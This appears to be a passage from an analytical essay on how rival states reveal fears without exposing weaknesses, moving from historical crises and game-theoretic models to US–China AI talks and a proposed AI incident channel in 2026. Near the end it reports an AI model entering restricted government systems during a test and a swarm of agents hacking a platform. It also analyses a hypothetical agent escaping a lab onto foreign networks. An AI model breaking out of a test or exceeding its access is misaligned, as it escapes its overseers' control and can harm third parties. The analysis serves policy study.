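|---|---|---|---|
| What the government disclosed | British and French dread of war | Soviet fear of an invasion of Cuba, and both leaders' fear of war | Little for years, then a true denial that it had weapons |
| Channel | Leaders' meetings and public speeches | Private letters, a broadcast and a secret meeting | Declarations and inspections that other rivals could follow |
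| Response | Hitler demanded more, then took most of it by agreement | Kennedy promised not to invade and secretly gave up the missiles in Turkey | The United States did not believe the denial and invaded |
| Another explanation | Hitler had already decided to destroy Czechoslovakia | American military superiority forced Khrushchev to retreat | Washington wanted Saddam gone, and past lies had ruined his credibility |

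### Why famous cases mislead

Historians study crises, and a disclosure that prevents one leaves them little to study. Suppose that in 100 disputes a government quietly tells its rival what it fears. In 80, the rival adjusts its plans and no crisis follows. The other 20 become crises, and 15 of those end badly. Someone who reads only about the crises will conclude that disclosure fails three times in four, although only 15 of the 100 disputes ended badly.

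Governments also choose which rivals to tell, and this has the opposite effect. Suppose that admitting fear calms 80 per cent of frightened rivals and 20 per cent of rivals who are out for gain, and that the two kinds are equally common. If governments can usually tell them apart, so that nine in ten admissions go to frightened rivals, 74 per cent will succeed. A government that relied on this figure and confided in every rival would succeed only half the time.

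We can't assume these errors cancel out, because nobody knows how large either one is. Secrecy also makes the cases harder to compare. American officials denied for decades that they had traded away missiles in Turkey to end the Cuban missile crisis. Until the deal became widely known in the late 1980s, many people took the crisis as proof that firmness alone makes a rival retreat. Chamberlain's failure was public from the start, and politicians have cited it against concessions ever since.

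The large studies reduce selection bias but do not remove it. Katagiri and Min counted Soviet messages in calm weeks as well as tense ones, but the period they chose was severely tense overall. Trager's collection includes decades without a major crisis, but it contains only signals that somebody wrote down. Min's study covers almost every war between states in his period, but because it covers only wars, it leaves out disputes that talks settled before fighting began.

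### What the studies and cases have in common

The Berlin and Cuban missile crises both support using private channels for sensitive disclosures. Over Berlin, private threats had more effect than public ones, and over Cuba, the two leaders could settle the question of US missiles in Turkey only in secret. But privacy isn't enough if the listener distrusts the messenger, as when the United States dismissed Zhou Enlai's warning in 1950. Privacy also didn't protect Chamberlain, who made his first concession to Hitler in private.

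Words also worked best alongside acts the rival could see. White House officials reacted most strongly to Soviet actions, and Hitler agreed to a conference after the British fleet had mobilized. American aircraft photographed Soviet crews dismantling the missile sites in Cuba, so Kennedy did not have to rely on Khrushchev's promise. Saddam had no such photographs of the weapons he had destroyed in secret eleven years earlier.

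The type of fear mattered too. Khrushchev feared for Cuba and told Kennedy that a pledge not to invade would relieve that fear. The pledge was a small concession compared with a war. Chamberlain mainly feared war, which Hitler could relieve only by not attacking, and Hitler was able to demand concessions in return.

A rival may still not believe what it hears. In his reply to the reviewers, Trager argues that expectations can confirm themselves. If two governments treat every concession as weakness, only a weak one will dare to concede, but if they allow that a concession may be an attempt at a good bargain, stronger governments will concede too. Another reviewer, Marcus Holmes, gives the example of the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, who visited Israel in 1977. The visit led his foreign minister to resign and the Arab League to expel Egypt, and extremists later killed Sadat over the peace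 with Israel. Even so, Israeli defence officials suspected a trick, and the prime minister, Menachem Begin, remained unconvinced that Sadat wanted peace. The two countries' 1979 treaty gave Israel a signed commitment and a timetable for withdrawing from Sinai in stages, so Begin did not have to take Sadat's intentions on trust.

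## Can a state say what it fears without showing where it is weak?

The United States could check from the air that Soviet missiles were leaving Cuba. Usually, though, a rival can check a government's claims only if the government lets it look, and the rival may then see more than the government meant to show. Diplomats and theorists have proposed several ways for a government to reveal its fears and intentions while hiding its weak points.

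### Inspectors who see too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why governments seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though arms races leave both sides poorer. They argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete because a government can prove it is not cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they like. But an inspector who can search a base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. A workable agreement needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better by attacking.

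Suppose B has promised A not to build a certain weapon. If B cheats and A doesn't notice, B gains 30, but if A notices, the deal ends and B loses 20. B will therefore keep its promise only if A has at least a 60 per cent chance of catching it. The deal is worth 50 to A, so A will break it if attacking becomes worth more than that.

| How A checks | Chance of catching B | Value of attacking if the sites hold few other secrets | Value of attacking if they hold many |
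|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 30 per cent | 35 | 35 |
| Visits to declared factories | 65 per cent | 40 | 55 |
| Visits anywhere, at any time | 95 per cent | 45 | 70 |

If the sites hold few other secrets, factory visits are enough to keep both sides to the deal. If they hold many, B will cheat if A relies on satellites, and A will attack if B lets inspectors in, so no level of inspection works even though both sides would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections gave the inspecting side no military advantage, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

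Their theory fits the arms talks between the two world wars. The great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count in the shipyards. They never agreed on limits for armies and air forces, because checking those would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain also worried about revealing this to France, which relied on Britain's promise in the Locarno Treaty of 1925 to help defend it against Germany.

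Coe and Vaynman also offer a different account of why Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s. They draw on work by Gregory Koblentz, who argues that Saddam feared a coup more than he feared Iran. The United States was encouraging Iraqis to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding Iraq's weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning about his bodyguards.

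In recordings captured by the Americans, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to places connected with his personal security, such as his palaces. This pattern is hard to explain if he mainly wanted to keep Iran guessing. Koblentz finds no evidence for the Iran explanation. Saddam did tell his interrogator in 2004 that he had worried about Iran, but as a captive he had reason to present himself as his country's defender. Whichever fear mattered more, American officials mostly took his obstruction as proof that he still had weapons.

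A closed state has more to lose from inspection than an open one. In July 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military bases and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Khrushchev rejected the proposal, which became known as Open Skies, as a way to spy. Americans published much of what Soviet aircraft would have photographed, whereas American planners had few reliable maps of Soviet bases. The flights would also have shown that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range bombers than American intelligence believed. The United States found this out anyway by flying U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union from 1956. The photographs eased American fears of a surprise attack and also helped American planners choose targets.

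In 1992 members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed a treaty that allowed such flights, with rules to limit what they revealed. The country being photographed received three days' notice, could inspect the aircraft and put its own officers on board, and could obtain copies of the pictures. The pictures were sharp enough to tell a tank from a lorry but showed little finer detail. By then the largest powers had good satellites, so they learned little new from the flights. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* adds that Russia suspended its part in the transparency arrangements of New START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

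Better technology can let inspectors see less and still catch cheating. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile enough to hide from satellites. American officials later realized they could not accept such inspections of their own factories. They devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a Soviet plant was a banned type, without revealing other missiles' technical details. The Soviet leadership also came to think that its generals objected to inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. In 1987 the two sides signed a treaty banning the missiles.

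### Telling a mediator instead of the rival

Coe and Vaynman point out that a state could also let an outside monitor look at everything and report only whether the state was keeping its promise. Both sides would have to trust the monitor to report cheating and keep the rest secret. The CIA's use of the inspectors in Iraq shows why Saddam did not trust them.

A mediator has a harder task than a monitor, because it must find a settlement and cannot check what it hears. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows how a mediator can still help. Suppose two rivals dispute something worth 100, and a war would destroy 30 of it. Each side is equally likely to be strong or weak, and knows only its own strength. In a war, a strong side takes the remaining 70 from a weak one, while two equal sides get 35 each. A strong side that doesn't know its rival's strength expects 52.5 from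 fighting, so it will refuse an even split of 50 each.

Applied to this case, their equations give the best results the two sides can reach by speaking to the mediator separately or by telling each other directly how strong they are.

| The two sides | What the mediator does | What happens in direct talks |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 | They settle at 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 in 62.5 per cent of cases, otherwise 50–50 | They settle at 70–30 |
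| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 half the time, otherwise gives up and they fight | They settle at 50–50 in 20 per cent of cases, otherwise they fight |
| Overall chance of war | 12.5 per cent | 20 per cent |

A weak side that admits its weakness directly to a strong rival always gets 30. If it tells the mediator instead, it sometimes gets 50, because the mediator doesn't always pass the admission on. A strong side offered a 50–50 split can't tell whether its rival is also strong or is a weak side the mediator is protecting. It puts the chance of a weak rival at about 43 per cent, which makes fighting worth exactly 50, so it accepts.

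Some risk of war has to remain, because if two sides that both claimed to be strong always got an even split, every weak side would claim to be strong. A weak side is less tempted to lie when admitting weakness does it less harm, so the mediator can let strong pairs settle more often than they could in direct talks. In this model, a mediator who can only make suggestions prevents as many wars as an arbitrator who could enforce a settlement.

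This depends on the mediator meeting the two sides separately, as Henry Kissinger did in the Middle East in the 1970s, and keeping their secrets. The mediator must also be willing to walk away from talks that could have succeeded. Hörner and colleagues accept that mediation may do no better than direct talks if nobody believes the mediator would walk away. A mediator who badly wants a deal may therefore be easier to deceive.

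Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila tested a version of the model in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (2020). Pairs of participants sent messages about their strength either to each other or to a computer programmed as the ideal mediator. People admitted weakness more often to the computer, as the theory predicts, but they did not reach peace more often.

One reason, as the example shows, is that strong sides are exactly indifferent between accepting 50–50 and fighting. If one weak side in ten lies to the mediator, the chance that a strong side's rival is weak rises from 42.9 to 43.7 per cent. Fighting is then worth slightly more than 50, and every strong side that follows its own interest refuses the proposal. The participants reacted less sharply, but enough of them refused the proposal to cancel the mediator's advantage. Casella and colleagues also found that many poor choices barely reduced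 the payoff of the person making them but made conflict much more likely. Two-thirds of the weaker players lost no more than 5 per cent compared with their best option, so they had little reason to learn to do better.

A mediator's discretion also helps only with some secrets, because the difference Fey and Ramsay found between secret costs and secret strength matters here too. If my rival's secret is how much a war would hurt it, the secret doesn't change what the war is worth to me, so hiding it cannot make me more willing to settle. Hiding the rival's strength may make me more willing, because its strength does affect what the war is worth to me. In earlier work, Fey and Ramsay found that mediators had no advantage over direct talks when the secrets concerned costs.

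Fey and Ramsay also describe how an outsider could prevent war by paying the rivals. In the earlier example, each side would lose 10 by fighting over a prize worth 100, and A needed at least 50 and a strong B at least 60 to accept peace. An outsider that added 10 could give both sides enough to rule out war. If each side would lose 15 by fighting, they would need no outside help, because A would accept 45 and a strong B 55. Fey and Ramsay warn that when the rivals would lose little by fighting, the payment may have to be nearly as large as the prize. American aid to Egypt and Israel after their 1979 treaty may have worked partly in this way, though it also bought the United States influence.

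### Speaking privately

A government may hide its fears from the public more than from its rival. Shuhei Kurizaki argues that making threats in private spares embarrassment both to the side that gives way and to the side that backs down from its threat.

Suppose A threatens B over an issue worth 30 to B. If B resists, it loses 40 if A fights and nothing if A was bluffing. Giving way in private would mean losing 30, so B gives way if it thinks there is more than a 75 per cent chance that A will fight. Giving way in public would also humiliate B's leader, which adds a loss of 20. The total of 50 is more than B would lose in a war, so B resists whatever it believes about A.

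Britain's dispute with the United States over the Alaska-Canada boundary fits this argument. In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt let British ministers know privately that he would settle the line by force if a joint tribunal failed to agree. The tribunal's British member sided with the Americans on the main points. Britain could present the outcome as a legal ruling, although Canadians were furious.

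Private threats are easier to abandon than public ones, so bluffing is more tempting. Kurizaki argues that private threats can still work when the stakes of a war are high enough to make the other side cautious. Privacy might help an admission of fear more than it helps a threat. A leader who publicly says "your missiles frighten us" risks being called weak at home, and a rival that then removes the missiles seems to be giving in. But the two sides can rely on privacy only if both have reason to keep the secret, as Kennedy and Khrushchev did over the missiles in Turkey.

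Speed matters too. Khrushchev's private letter of 26 October 1962 took most of a day to reach Kennedy. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, soon called the hotline. It carried written messages, because leaders might misunderstand each other's speech. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying to the ship only to find out what had happened. The message explained an intention that Soviet commanders could easily have misread, and it revealed no weakness.

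Two days later Kosygin used the same line to warn that the Soviet Union might take military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved the American fleet closer to the Syrian coast. A fast channel carries threats as well as reassurance, and it doesn't make either more believable. It helps most when both sides want to clear up an accident or misunderstanding, which is also the purpose of an incident channel for AI.

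### Small steps that the rival can return

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that a government could ease a rival's fears through a series of small concessions. It would announce each step in advance, carry it out on schedule, and invite the rival to reciprocate but not require it. No step would be large enough to weaken the government's ability to defend itself or strike back. If the rival reciprocated, the government could take larger steps. If the rival took advantage, the government would answer in proportion and then return to the plan.

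Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet press printed the speech, and in August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning such tests. But they had been negotiating over testing since 1958, and the Cuban crisis had frightened both leaders, so the concession may have mattered less than its timing suggests.

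Andrew Kydd's argument about reassuring gestures also explains why a first step might work. Suppose a state gains 20 if its rival returns its cooperation and loses 80 if the rival exploits it. It should cooperate only if it thinks the rival is at least 80 per cent likely to be trustworthy. By first making a smaller concession that an untrustworthy state would not make, a state can raise its rival's trust in it above such a threshold before either side risks the full amount.

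Kydd applies this to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have lost much more from these cuts than one that wanted only to defend itself. The Soviet Union was also short of money and may have reduced its forces partly for that reason, but the cuts made an invasion harder whatever the motive.

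Step-by-step exchange is riskier with secrets than with weapons, because a government can't take back a secret it has revealed. If it withdraws a tenth of its missiles and its rival does not respond, it can stop and perhaps bring them back. But if it has ten weak points and reveals them one at a time, the rival can reciprocate until it knows nine, then attack all nine at once. Osgood's method therefore suits disclosures of plans, such as the date of an exercise, which lose their military value once the event is over. It could also suit disclosures of weak points that the government is about to repair.

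### Proof and the meaning of silence

A government that can prove a claim may not need to make concessions. Suppose B's army could have any strength from 0 to 100, B can prove its strength without effort or expense, and A makes better offers to stronger rivals. If B stayed silent whatever its strength, A would assume an average strength of 50, so a B stronger than that would prove it. A would then assume that a silent B had an average strength of 25, so a B stronger than 25 would also prove its strength. Eventually only the weakest possible B would have nothing to gain from proving its strength, and A would treat silence as a sign of weakness. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out this argument in 1981.

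American officials reasoned similarly about Iraq, and they were wrong because Saddam had another reason to keep inspectors out. The argument also fails if proof is expensive or if a strong army would be easier to defeat once the enemy had seen it.

Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, examine another exception, in which the listener can use the truth to take the whole gain from a deal. A buyer who proves how much a house is worth to them will have to pay that much. In the first bargaining example, a B that proved its low cost of war would receive a share of 30, exactly what it expected from fighting, so it had no reason to offer proof.

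B can do better by proving only part of the truth. Suppose B will concede up to some limit, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and fight if A demands more. A gets nothing from a war. If B reveals nothing, A does best by demanding 50, and B fights half the time. Now suppose B can prove which range its limit falls in.

| Band that B proves | A's best demand |
|---|---|
| 50 to 100 | 50 |
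| 25 to 50 | 25 |
| 12.5 to 25 | 12.5 |

The bands continue to halve in the same way. A always does best by demanding the bottom of the band, and B accepts. Whatever its limit, B never faces a higher demand than it would have faced by staying silent, and A's average gain rises from 25 to about 33. B has revealed which band its limit is in, but not the exact limit.

Ali and colleagues prove that a very wide range of partial disclosures can be stable in settings of this kind, and so can disclosing nothing. In some of the possible outcomes, the side with the secret would have been better off unable to prove anything. So partial proof can work in theory, but the theory doesn't predict that rivals will use it. A government would also find it hard to prove that its limit lies within a band, because a limit is a fact about what its leaders would do. Physical facts are easier to prove. The sensor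 for the 1987 missile treaty, for example, proved one fact about each missile while hiding the others.

### Disclosure on condition

Sometimes no sensor can separate what a rival needs to know from what it could exploit. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) ask what would happen if each side could reveal its secrets only to a rival that had already committed not to misuse them. They are mainly interested in how AI systems might bargain, but their main example involves two countries.

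Country 1 offers country 2 a share of some territory, and they fight if country 2 refuses. Country 2 knows whether its army is strong or weak. It also has a weak point in one of two places, and country 1 does not know which. If country 2 lets in inspectors to prove its strength, they will also find the weak point.

Suppose the territory is worth 100 and a war costs each side 10. Country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so fighting is worth 60 or 20 to it. Country 1 thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that country 2 is strong. It offers 20 because this gives it 68 on average, while offering 60, which country 2 would accept whether strong or weak, would leave it with 40. If country 2 is strong, it refuses the offer of 20 and they fight.

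Country 1 can also make a surprise attack on one of the two places. If it picks the right one, it gains 10 and country 2 loses 15, but if it picks the wrong one, country 1 loses 15. It won't attack on a guess, because it would lose 2.5 on average.

| If country 2 is strong | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps inspectors out, and they fight | 20 | 60 |
| It lets inspectors in without conditions | 50 | 45 |
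| Both sides bind themselves first | 30 | 70 |

In the second row, country 1 offers 60, keeps 40, and then attacks the weak point. Country 2 prefers war to that outcome, so it keeps the inspectors out. In the third row, country 1 commits in advance to offer a strong country 2 70 and to leave the weak point alone. A weak country 2 still gets 20. Country 1 now averages 70 instead of 68 because it no longer fights a strong opponent, so both sides have reason to accept the arrangement.

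Each country commits through a device, which can be thought of as a computer program that acts for the country and can read the other country's program. If the other program is the agreed one, the device discloses its country's secret and carries out the agreed deal. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and chooses the response that most limits the other country's gains. In an earlier proposal, devices disclosed their secrets regardless and then punished any side that did not do the same, which left the honest side exposed. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that their devices can support any possible outcome that gives each side, whatever its secret, at least as much as it could get while the others were punishing it, including all such outcomes without waste.

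Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would be fragile, since two countries might write different programs with the same aim. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed a program that simulates the other to see how it would behave. If two such programs simulated each other, each simulation would start another, and they would never finish. So each program has a small chance of disclosing and cooperating without checking, which eventually ends the chain. A cheat can exploit this, but only slightly. If the chance is 1 in 100 and the highest possible payoff is 100, their formula limits the gain to about 2.

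With more than two players, the programs also need a shared random signal so that they all stop checking at the same time. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), two players don't need this signal.

The result rests on strong assumptions. Each side must be able to prove its secrets and unable to fake them. Each side must also be able to read the other's program and be sure that it controls what the other does. Above all, neither side can change its mind after learning the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor present AI systems have these abilities. A government has no program that its rival could read, and a later leader could order the surprise attack despite the treaty. Fearon's commitment problem returns, since country 1 would gain 10 by breaking its word once it knew where to strike.

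Letting a rival read a program might also give away the secret stored in it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies would examine each other and report only what both had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would delete its contents. The developers would have to cooperate to build programs that could understand each other. The two sides would also have to settle on one deal, because country 2 would prefer 75 to 70 and country 1 would prefer to give only 65.

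## What have the United States and China told each other about AI?

No institution today can make two governments reveal their secrets and stop each from exploiting the other's, so the United States and China have to rely on ordinary diplomacy. They have held only a few talks about AI since 2024. Their officials have often said what they fear from the technology and from each other. They have disclosed some limits, mostly by naming subjects they will not negotiate, but have volunteered very little about their weaknesses.

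### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first talks devoted to AI. Afterwards the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese government said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two governments issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks while Joe Biden was president.

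At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had suspended talks on nuclear arms control four months earlier, in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, so even a short joint statement was a change. Neither side could check the other's intentions, and a government that secretly planned to automate its launch decisions would have promised the same. But neither government had an obvious reason to want a computer to start a nuclear war, so each had less cause than usual to suspect the other of lying.

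During President Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety (*U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). He said they could have a "wholesome" dialogue because the United States was "in the lead". He may have meant this for American viewers, but he also signalled to Beijing that Washington's willingness to talk might depend on staying ahead. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the Americans wanted rules that would keep China behind.

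The summit produced little at first. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. They agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that they define the phrase differently. It also argues that the new trade board excluded the hardest subjects, including AI, advanced chips and export controls. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026), however, called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

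### The September agreement

Over the summer American officials spoke openly about their fear of China. Bessent called China getting ahead America's biggest risk on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In early September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). These remarks are credible because Beijing did not want to hear them. They also suggest that Washington is unlikely to give up its lead in return for safety.

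On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying, and China called the accusation groundless. Four days later Dario Amodei, who runs the American company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a slowdown to improve safety. But he was afraid of slowing down alone, and Lim and Kok quote his warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the US and the world".

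On 20 September Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He said it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency". Before the meeting, the newspaper Nikkei reported that the Americans planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats.

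China's public account of the meeting listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the proposal. China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, said only that the talks had been "not bad". Beijing accepted the proposal within the week, during Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

The two governments then published nearly identical sentences. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for "SI incidents". China's list of results, published by Xinhua in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has an "AI Dialogue", an exchange in November and a channel for "AI incidents". According to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Researchers generally reserve it for systems far more capable than people,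 but Trump uses it for AI in general, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. Still, an official who wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that the model involved was not superintelligent.

Both sides also stated limits. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Kratsios was refusing something China wanted, since Xi had asked for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that "respect" between the two countries includes respect for territorial integrity, for each country's political system, and for the other side's "core interests and major concerns" (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive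 China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). None of these is about AI, but they indicate what China may expect the United States to leave alone in return for cooperation.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in New York on 10 November. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he said the aim was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. He expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to set up a direct channel for prompt warnings about serious incidents. He added that the two governments "should harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*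 (2026).

Shi and Liu (2026) reported the speech more briefly for Xinhua, China's state news agency, in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*. They mentioned the shared risks and the misunderstandings but left out the testing methods and the alert channel. The omission may mean little, since they were covering a whole dinner in a few paragraphs. But the Chinese government's own summary of the dialogue had not listed testing or human authority over important decisions as areas of work either.

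Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) cites the Chinese foreign ministry as saying that Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. The ministry said Trump also called for cooperation, but it described no specific safety mechanism. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle AI.

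The next day Bessent said the leaders had gone further, agreeing that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers much more than the Lima statement, which was only about nuclear weapons, but it may require less. An officer who approves a computer's list of targets is "involved", although the computer may have made most of the decision. Bessent also switched between "any military decisions" and "major" operations. Without a joint text, each military could follow the agreement as it understood it and still accuse the other of breaking it.

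The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as the exchange on AI due in November.

### Which fears each government names

| Fear | What American officials have said | What Chinese officials have said |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with AI models | Bessent proposed the alert channel | Agreed to the channel but said little about it |
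| Losing control of AI | Bessent wants human judgment in command, while Trump has dismissed fears for humanity | Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control |
| Misuse | Officials have blamed Chinese models for cyberattacks and Chinese companies for distillation | Wang Yi said the two countries should jointly prevent "misuse and abuse", and China denies the distillation charge |
| Misunderstanding between the governments | Bessent called preventing it a main aim | Not in the September list |
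| Falling behind, or being held back | Bessent calls a Chinese lead the biggest risk | China objects to measures that would stop it catching up |

The United States and China have included their fears about AI itself in formal agreements, but they express their fears about each other mostly in speeches and accusations. This makes agreement easier because neither government has to accept the other's complaint. However, it leaves them without an agreed answer to the fears that drive their competition. China has not accepted that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger anyone, and the United States has not accepted that its restrictions are an attempt to hold China back.

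Trump and Xi also differ about how worrying AI is. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), a news report on the Washington summit, contrasts Trump's dismissal of fears that AI could threaten humanity with Xi's more measured remarks. Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Chinese officials therefore hear two American positions, and they have to guess whether Bessent's concern about serious incidents would still shape American policy if Trump decided it was slowing American companies down.

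### Chips, the subject outside the talks

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. China has pressed to reopen this issue more consistently than any other, but Greer said after the New York talks that the export controls were not part of them. He disclosed a clear limit by telling Beijing, in effect, not to expect better access to chips in return for cooperation on safety.

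On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls. The new restrictions also covered overseas data centres where Chinese companies could rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the best one China could buy under licence.

A Chinese official could see the chip controls as evidence that talk of stability was insincere. The official could at least as easily see them as consistent with what American officials had said, since they had maintained all along that they would compete, and Bessent had warned against illusions six days earlier. The foreign policy experts in Joseph's experiment trusted a country whose actions matched its diplomats' words. By that standard, the controls made American statements more credible, but they did so by confirming an intention to compete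 that China dislikes.

Beijing also loses little by complaining about the controls, because American officials already know that Chinese developers need more computing power than they can easily get. It has more reason to hide how fast its own chips are improving. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind" and points to how few H200s Chinese companies have ordered. But few orders could also mean that Chinese chips are good enough to replace the H200, or that the government wants companies to use them even though they are worse. If Bessent is wrong, Beijing gains nothing by correcting him, since Washington would probably respond with more controls.

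### What is missing from the incident channel

The two governments have agreed to create the channel but have not said publicly how it would work. On 3 October, a week after the agreement, Brown (2026) still reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that the United States would propose an alert system. As of 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), nobody had said who would staff the channel, which incidents a government should report, or what either side should do after an alert.

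Staffing matters because earlier hotlines have failed when nobody answered. In 1999 American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary. Whoever answers an AI alert would need the technical knowledge to understand it and the authority to reply. Economic officials negotiated the channel, while the two militaries are working on a separate memorandum on crisis communication. An AI agent that broke into a military network could fall under either arrangement.

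The threshold is harder to settle, as two incidents from the summer of 2026 show. In June, an OpenAI model entered restricted parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal test. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Neither was an attack on China, but a similar agent could have ended up on a Chinese network. The company running a model will usually learn of such an incident before its government does, yet the governments have announced no role for companies. Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. If a criminal in a third country misuses one, it isn't clear that China would know, or that the incident would count as involving a Chinese model.

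Even with a clear threshold, a government would not always want to report. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American laboratory. If China mistakes the agent's activity for an American attack, the United States loses 100. If the United States alerts China, it loses 15 because the alert reveals something about the agent's abilities and the laboratory's defences.

| Where the agent has gone | Chance China suspects an attack if the US says nothing | Chance after an alert | Expected loss from silence | Expected loss from an alert |
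|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese power company's computers | 40 per cent | 15 per cent | 40 | 30 |
| American computers only | 2 per cent | 1 per cent | 2 | 16 |

The United States would report the first incident and keep quiet about the second. If each side decides for itself what to report, the channel will mostly carry news of incidents that the other side might have noticed anyway. Near misses, from which both countries' laboratories could learn a lot, would stay secret. A shorter alert, limited to what the agent is doing and how to block it, might reduce the harm of exposure from 15 to 5. Reporting the first incident would then be more attractive, but silence would still be better in the second case.

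China would also have to decide whether to believe the alert, because a government that had launched the agent on purpose could still call it an accident. A warning sent before China finds the intrusion is more convincing than an explanation afterward. Instructions that let Chinese engineers shut the agent out would be even more convincing, since a real attacker would defeat its own attack by sending them.

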